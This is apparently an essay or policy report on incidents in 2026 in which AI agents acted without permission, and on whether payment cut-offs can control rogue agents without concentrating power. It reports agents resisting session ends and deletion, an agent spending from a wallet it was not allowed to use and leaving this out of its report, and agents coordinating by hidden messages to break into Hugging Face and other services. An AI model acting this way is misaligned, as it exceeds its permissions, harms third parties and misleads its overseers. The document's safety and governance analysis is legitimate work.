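OpenAI has described several incidents in which agents seeking web space, test tokens or the answers to an exam took things without permission. Only one of the incidents described here involved a payment.

On May 24, 2026, agents began writing to a free German wiki. Some of the pages helped them work out when their sessions were about to end. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that a moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting it, and that the agents responded with backup pages. Visitors from OpenAI's network, browsing as a person would, first appeared on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day. The timing suggests that OpenAI's staff ended it, about four weeks after it began. Until then, the moderator, who had no control over the agents, was the only person known to have acted against them. OpenAI said it had historically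 treated such behaviour largely as a research question.

On June 26, an internal OpenAI research model used a crypto wallet without permission to pay network fees, according to Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026). OpenAI had asked the model to update a crypto trading app, and testing the app on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum, required tokens for the fees. The model failed to get free tokens, so it used a wallet that already held some. The tokens had little real value. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* that the model also left the spending out of its report.

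No payment company could have refused that transaction. Ether has no issuer to freeze it, and the network accepts any payment with a valid signature. An alert for large sums would also have missed it because the fees were tiny. A wallet that asked its owner to approve each payment would have stopped the model. The omission is another reason to enforce spending limits outside the agent, since an agent's account of its spending may be incomplete.

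### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software, run with weaker safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. The agents were meant to work separately. Those stuck on hard tasks looked for the answers elsewhere, getting into OpenAI's own research systems and then into Hugging Face's. One unreleased model caused most of the trouble.

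| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on an OpenAI system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use by the agents causes an outage, and OpenAI's security team responds |
| July 8 | The agents are exchanging messages again |
| July 10–13 | The agents find passwords and break into Hugging Face's servers |
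| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and says so publicly |

An investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents took passwords, control of dozens of servers and a limited amount of private data without paying for any of it. Also without paying, they took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for later attacks.

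Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) quotes its July 16 statement, in which the company described an intrusion it had detected and responded to itself. OpenAI took 68 days from the first message to begin shutting the agents down, although the whole operation ran on OpenAI's own equipment. The people who saw the activity in May and the people who handled the outage in July had not connected the two.

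Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that OpenAI's engineers wiped the message board without knowing it existed while rebuilding the system affected by the outage. The agents found another way to communicate within two days. This accidental partial cut-off delayed them only briefly because they were still running. Stopping the tests, by contrast, worked because the model could not run without OpenAI's chips. Afterwards OpenAI locked away the model's weights, delayed large training runs and slowed some of its research.

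OpenAI later disclosed that an agent had used exposed passwords to enter four other online accounts, according to Lacsina, in *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by September 26 OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. In October it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

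### Agents that pay and agents that don't

Refusing payments can stop an agent that rents its servers, but not agents like ROME or those that attacked Hugging Face, which ran on chips their developers were paying for. The reported incidents may overrepresent agents that run on their developers' machines, because developers catch these agents partly by keeping records of what they do. An agent that rented its own server would leave its developer no such records, and the server company would have little reason to report a customer who paid on time. AISI's results suggest that such an agent would have trouble staying hidden and keeping its machine, but AISI tested models that are now old.

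Stolen cloud accounts are a harder case. If an agent rents servers through a company's account, the company pays the bill, and its bank sees an ordinary customer paying a regular supplier. Blocking the payment would punish the victim. The best safeguard is for someone at the company to check the bill. If the company normally spends $200,000 a month on cloud services, an agent costing $480 a day would add about 7%, which an accountant would probably question, but one costing $37 a day would add only about half of one percent. Chips that report their location would not help, because the stolen chips' computing would take place where the chips belong.

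An agent running on stolen computing power can lose access at any time, because the owner can change a password or wipe the machine. To keep running, the agent would have reason to move to its own servers, which would require an account, a name to put on it and a steady supply of money. Banks and cloud companies have their best chance of stopping the agent at that point, provided they check who is opening the account as well as whether the payment clears.

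## What the cases mean for the concentration of power

Banks and cloud companies that check who opens an account might stop a rogue AI agent, but they can also use those checks to turn people away. The table compares ten cases in which governments or companies used this power.

| Case | Who held the lever | Legal authority | Speed | Collateral harm | Way round | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
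| Iran, 2012 and 2018 | US and EU, through SWIFT | EU law in 2012, an American threat in 2018 | Two days in 2012, six months in 2018 | Asian refiners lost tanker insurance | Small Chinese banks, shell companies | Bank Mellat won in court but stayed listed for three more years |
| Russia, 2022 | US and EU; Visa and Mastercard | Sanctions law; the card companies' own choice | Four days for reserves, 16 for SWIFT | Russians abroad lost their cards | Home card system, yuan, roubles | A Moscow lawsuit with little hope in Europe |
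| International Criminal Court, 2025–26 | US president | 1977 emergency powers law | At once for officials, six months for the court | Groups that help the court | European payment services, Swiss email | Lawsuits in New York; an unused EU statute |
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | PayPal, Visa, Mastercard, banks | Company rules | Three weeks | Its Icelandic host lost a card gateway | Bitcoin, a friendly foundation | Contract ruling after more than two years |
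| Canada's convoy, 2022 | Cabinet and police, through banks | Emergency order | Days | Spouses with joint accounts | An American donation site that rejected a Canadian freeze | Accounts reopened within ten days; case still in court |
| Steam and Itch.io, 2025 | Card networks and banks | Contract rules | Days | Developers of lawful games | Free games, other processors | None for developers |
| Chips for China, since 2022 | US Commerce Department | Export control law | At once for new chips, years for the effect | Buyers elsewhere who now need licences | Smuggling, rented chips, Huawei | A licence, sometimes at a price |
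| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft | No law required it | Four days | Staff lost their email | An Indian email provider | Lawsuit; service back in eight days |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Export order on disputed grounds | Same evening | Every customer in the world | Older models | Government lifted the order after 18 days |
| AI agents at US banks, 2026 | The banks | Contracts with customers | Days to weeks | Customers whose agents did no harm | Another bank's card, one-time cards | Changing banks |

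### What the cases share

In all ten cases the cut-off came before any hearing, and no judge had approved it. The targets that needed a court ruling waited years. Those that recovered within weeks did so without one, because a government or company reversed its decision, in Nayara's case after a lawsuit.

In at least seven of the ten cases, companies also turned away people whom their own country's law did not require them to refuse. This adds to the power of a government that can frighten companies, because it gets refusals it never has to order or defend.

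The harm spread well beyond the cut-offs' intended targets. The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) describes how fear of secondary sanctions threatens the work of groups that file briefs, supply evidence and represent victims at the court. The coalition has more than 2,500 member organisations in over 150 countries, while the United States has sanctioned only a handful of such groups.

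Cut-offs worked best on targets that had little to lose by giving in. Valve dropped some adult games within five days to keep its payment methods. Russia kept fighting, the court's judges kept ruling against Israel, and Iran signed a nuclear agreement only after three years of lost oil sales. So control of a financial chokepoint gives more power over businesses and private people, who depend on the financial system and cannot build another, than over large states.

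### Where payments differ from computing

Payments are most concentrated in the middle, at the few card networks that connect thousands of banks. The AI supply chain instead becomes more concentrated upstream, from the models that customers use towards the inputs, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that measures concentration at every layer on one scale.

As a result, the fastest levers in computing are easier to escape than the slower ones. A cloud or model provider can close an account in minutes, but it has competitors. Chip makers have very few competitors, but the chips they have sold keep running. Whoever controlled the chip supply could hold a rival back for years but could not silence an opponent overnight. A card network or bank can come close to doing that.

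Some lost services also take longer to replace than others. Russia moved its domestic card payments onto its own system in about a year. China, with far more money and engineers, has spent four years trying to replace Nvidia's best chips and still wants to buy them. A customer who loses a cloud account also loses access to their files as well as the service, whereas a declined payment leaves the money with the payer.

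*Artificial Intelligence* also draws on economists who argue that market power gives a company the means and the motive to acquire political power, which it can use to protect its market. If these economists are right, the few companies at these points will have growing influence over the rules meant to restrain them.

### Why agents might change the balance

Concentration of power means that a few people or bodies gain control over others that those others cannot check. Two works explain why AI might cause this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies have served people partly because they needed people to run them, and that this need will shrink as AI takes over the work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more sudden danger. Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed many others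 to cooperate, and AI systems could do those people's jobs.

Both works are mainly about other subjects, but their reasoning applies to payments because a bank freeze has until now needed police to name people, staff to find their accounts and companies to carry out the order. There are four reasons to think AI would make this lever of control stronger.

### Cheaper refusals

Declining a payment already takes almost no effort, but deciding whom to refuse takes a lot. The Canadian banks that were told to look for protesters in the news could have left that search to an AI system.

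Suppose a bank has ten million customers and a clerk needs half an hour to check each one. Checking them all would take five million hours, or about a year's work for 2,500 people. If an AI system could check each customer for one cent, the whole job would cost $100,000.

Cheap searches also flag many innocent people when the people sought are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million customers took part in a protest, and the system finds 900 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It then flags about 10,000 customers who did not take part. If every flagged account is frozen, roughly eleven of every twelve frozen accounts belong to these customers.

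Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose automated oversight for a different purpose. They expect agents to trade too fast for human review to prevent something like the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices that researchers attribute to automated trading. AI overseers would flag suspicious activity, automated adjudicators would place temporary holds on accounts, and people would see only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. Most of the 10,000 wrong freezes would look routine, so few would reach a person unless the account owners had a right to request human review.

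Automated checks could also help harmless customers keep their bank accounts. Banks often drop students and small charities because a careful check would cost more than such customers bring in. If a check cost a few cents, banks could afford to keep them. But the same checks would help a government find its opponents, so whether automation concentrates power depends on who orders the checks.

### Finer targets

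An identifier for each agent would let a bank block one malfunctioning session without disrupting the rest of its owner's business. Tomašev and colleagues propose adding credentials, signed digital certificates that regulators could revoke like licences. They even consider outlawing transactions with unregistered agents, so that authorities could expel rule-breakers from the network.

More precise controls would spare bystanders such as the Canadian spouses, but bystanders have also acted as a check. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 deprived every Anthropic customer of both models, and the number of complaints may have helped end it after 18 days. An order that stopped agents from buying printing for one opposition party would inconvenience almost nobody else. The party might not notice the order, since a user whose agent found no available printer would probably blame the printers.

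*Virtual Agent Economies* describes a partial defence against political targeting. An agent could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything more, to show that it has enough money for a purchase without showing its budget, or that its owner lives in a certain town without naming the owner. Tomašev and colleagues propose this for privacy, but it would also make political targeting harder, because officials cannot single out an agent they cannot recognise.

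To stop one person from posing as thousands, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some benefits should require proof that a unique human being stands behind an agent. One such scheme scans people's irises. If many services required the same proof, its issuer would hold a new chokepoint, and a person refused it would lose access to all those services at once. Their proposal would allow several competing schemes, which reduces the danger as long as services accept more than one.

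### Paying without an agent

Control over agents gives little power over people who can make their own payments. Kulveit and colleagues expect that option to narrow. They suggest that people may one day be unable to take part in culture without AI, much as they need lawyers to deal with the legal system, and they describe financial markets that move too fast for anyone to join unaided.

Prices could push people the same way. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. If an agent got prices 5% lower on $30,000 of spending a year, a person who shopped without one would pay $1,500 more. Habit would also make agents harder to give up. Guillou coped with American sanctions partly because, at 50, he remembered life without the internet.

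So far there is little evidence that this is happening to payments. Agents' stablecoin payments are still tiny compared with card spending, and the largest American banks insist that people approve transfers themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has not paused in 2026, but better models do not force shops to close their checkout pages. A law guaranteeing people a way to pay without an agent would cost little while most people still pay that way.

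As one remedy, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) suggests developing AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep pace with AI competitors. These delegates could deepen people's dependence on financial chokepoints. A delegate that handled its owner's money would need a bank's consent, and anyone able to cut off the delegate could shut its owner out of the decisions it was making.

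### Fewer people to object

Kulveit and colleagues point out that police and soldiers can refuse orders, and that officials use judgement when they apply a law. AI systems that obey their operators would not challenge an order out of personal conviction. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leader could replace officials with AI systems loyal to him alone, or that somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust.

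The cases include no bank clerk who refused to freeze an account. The manager of Banca Etica regretted having to close Albanese's account but closed it. Refusals came from institutions and their leaders, as when the US Treasury declined to put WikiLeaks on the sanctions list or when Amodei turned down the Pentagon's terms. On this evidence, replacing clerks with AI would remove less resistance than the theory suggests.

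Staff mattered more as witnesses. Court employees told the Associated Press about Khan's email, and unnamed sources told Axios about AI agents in customers' bank accounts. Suppose 40 people handle a secret order to freeze an opposition party's money, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%. If AI systems do most of the work and only three people know, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. Colleagues influence each other, so the real figures would differ, but secrecy gets much easier when fewer people know.

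AI systems might take over as witnesses. Tomašev and colleagues want tamper-proof records of everything agents do, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup. But records help only if someone outside the institution may read them, and a trained refusal helps only if the person giving the orders cannot switch to another model. When Anthropic held to its two exceptions, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed and signed a deal with OpenAI. The loss of witnesses seems the most serious of the four concerns because it would hide the other abuses.

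### Can agents simply switch?

Agents can change providers much faster than people. A person may need days to open a new account, while an agent could try ten payment services in a minute. If each provider refuses independently with probability p, the chance that all n refuse is pⁿ. If p is one half, two providers both refuse 25% of the time, and ten all refuse about 0.1% of the time. On these assumptions, agents would weaken every chokepoint they encountered.

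The assumption of independence does most of the work. If all ten providers obey one state and it orders them to refuse, they all refuse, and a hundred more under the same state would make no difference. Let s be the chance that the state gives such an order, and suppose the providers otherwise decide for themselves. The chance that the agent finds no provider is then:

s + (1 − s)pⁿ

The table uses p = 50% and s = 5%.

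| Providers | All refuse, if independent | All refuse, if one state may order it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 28.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 100 | Almost never | 5.0% |

Adding providers beyond ten hardly reduces the risk of a complete cut-off, but adding providers in a second country does. If the second country's government would also order refusals 5% of the time, independently of the first, and the agent has plenty of providers in both countries, the chance of a complete cut-off falls to about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

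Secondary sanctions weaken this protection. When the United States got Chinese banks to return Russian payments, two governments' decisions in effect became one. Kiel (2026), in *Intervention ohne Zielstaat*, treats the American listing of the International Criminal Court as a violation of sovereignty, even though the listing targets no state. The objection makes sense in terms of this protection, because the listing affects companies and banks whose own governments want the court to function.

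Providers can also act alike without being ordered to. The largest American banks restricted agents within six weeks of each other. Steam's processors and their banks were all subject to the same Mastercard rule. Even an agent with ten wallets and ten facilitators usually pays in a token that Circle can freeze. Shared identifiers would strengthen this tendency, because a provider that saw another's complaint about an agent would be more likely to refuse that agent too. Tomašev and colleagues recommend open standards to prevent "walled gardens", in which agents can deal only with one company's partners. Open standards would give an agent more providers to try but would not change s.

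### The rogue agent and the dissident

A rogue agent that switches providers in this way can keep buying as long as one of them will serve it, so an off switch works only if nearly all of them refuse together. A government that could arrange such a refusal could also have providers refuse a dissident's agent.

An opposition group under an authoritarian government might use an agent to collect donations, pay a server company and order leaflets. To protect itself, the group might spread its money over many unregistered wallets and run an open-weight model on its own machine. A sensible designer of rogue-agent alarms would look for the same signs, and a bank that examined only the payments could not tell the group's agent from a rogue one.

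Dimon applied the word "rogue" to agents whose customers had mostly invited them in, and Rubio applied it to a court with 125 member states. The label therefore does not establish who belongs in which category.

Unlike a rogue agent, the dissident's agent has a person behind it who could come forward. In a country with fair courts, a rule that restored payments to any agent with an accountable owner would work reasonably well. The dissident cannot use it, because coming forward would put her in prison. A zero-knowledge proof could show that some real person had accepted responsibility for the agent without revealing who. But people lend and sell credentials, and an agent might steal one, so this method would also let some rogue agents through.

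*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly finds that, for AI in general, neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. The outcome depends on whether those in charge are accountable and whether others can contest their decisions. The paper also warns that concentration alone does not prove that disaster follows, since one would have to show why the means of correcting abuses fail.

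Today, too much power to refuse payments is a greater risk than too little. Refusing payments would have stopped almost none of the agent incidents reported so far, whereas governments and companies have repeatedly cut off people and lawful organisations. That favours a narrow power that an authority can use quickly against a particular agent but cannot easily keep in force. This would change if agents began to pay for their own operation, because a slow or partial refusal would then do much more harm.

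### Safeguards on those who hold the lever

An agent can empty an account in seconds, so judges cannot approve every refusal in advance, but they could decide how long a refusal lasts. A bank might hold an agent's payments immediately and need a court order to extend the hold beyond three days. The owners of the USDC frozen over the Argentine token got it back within months because a court had ordered the freeze and they could contest the order, while Riverstone had no order to contest. Court orders would protect the dissident less, because the dissident's government may control the judges.

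A time limit puts the burden of acting on whoever wants a refusal to continue. It works badly if they can also approve the renewal themselves. An American emergency declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979. The EU's freeze on Russia's reserves came up for renewal every six months, and any member could veto the renewal until the EU dropped the time limit.

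Advance notice is a different kind of time limit, and it works better against institutions than against agents. The International Criminal Court has six months before the American sanctions take full effect. *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch government had prepared for weeks and had discussed with the Commission how to use the blocking statute quickly. Yet a month later, according to *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (EconoTimes, 2026), Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, still called the statute a last resort, and the Commission had no date for using it. A rogue agent would make better use of the warning by moving its money, as Unit 8200 moved its data.

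Publishing data on refusals would help most with those that nobody admits to. Anyone can count the addresses that Tether and Circle have frozen, because the freezes appear on a blockchain, but outsiders can't count the accounts a bank has closed out of nervousness. Banks could publish how many customers and agents they refused, broken down by who requested the refusal and on what ground, and how many refusals they reversed. These totals would not expose anyone's affairs or warn a suspect. A company that blocks an agent should also tell the agent's owner, after a short delay if police can show a need for secrecy.

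Records kept for that purpose can also expose customers to surveillance. Albu reports that Bank of America is working with agent providers to make sure customers can trace money that an agent has moved. A customer needs such a trail to prove a mistake, but the police could use it to learn where she shops and whom she supports, which is what the Canadian appeal judges objected to. Giving her access to the trail does not require giving it to the police.

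An appeal is worth little if it costs more than the loss. The café owner whose agent cannot pay for milk will not hire a lawyer, so she needs a person at the bank who must answer within days, and an outside ombudsman who can overrule the bank at little cost to her. Game developers on Steam would need a right to appeal to the bank or card network that handles the store's payments.

Compensation for wrongful refusals would not by itself stop over-compliance, because it is too small compared with the losses banks fear. A bank that expects to lose €100,000 by keeping a risky customer would rather drop her and pay €5,000 in compensation. To keep her, it would also need protection from penalties if it had checked her carefully.

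Splitting authority means that one body keeps the register of agents, another can order a refusal and a third reviews the order. Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar division for powerful AI, with several bodies controlling access. The calculation about providers applies to officials too. If two officials decide independently and each would approve an abusive order 10% of the time, both would approve it 1% of the time. The second official adds almost no protection if one president can dismiss them both.

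A division of power also has to survive emergencies. Trump sanctioned the International Criminal Court by emergency order within weeks of a sanctions bill failing in the Senate. The same problem would arise with a switch for AI agents, since a spreading rogue agent is the sort of event for which governments declare emergencies. The switch's legal basis would therefore have to state which powers an emergency adds and who, other than the person declaring it, can end it.
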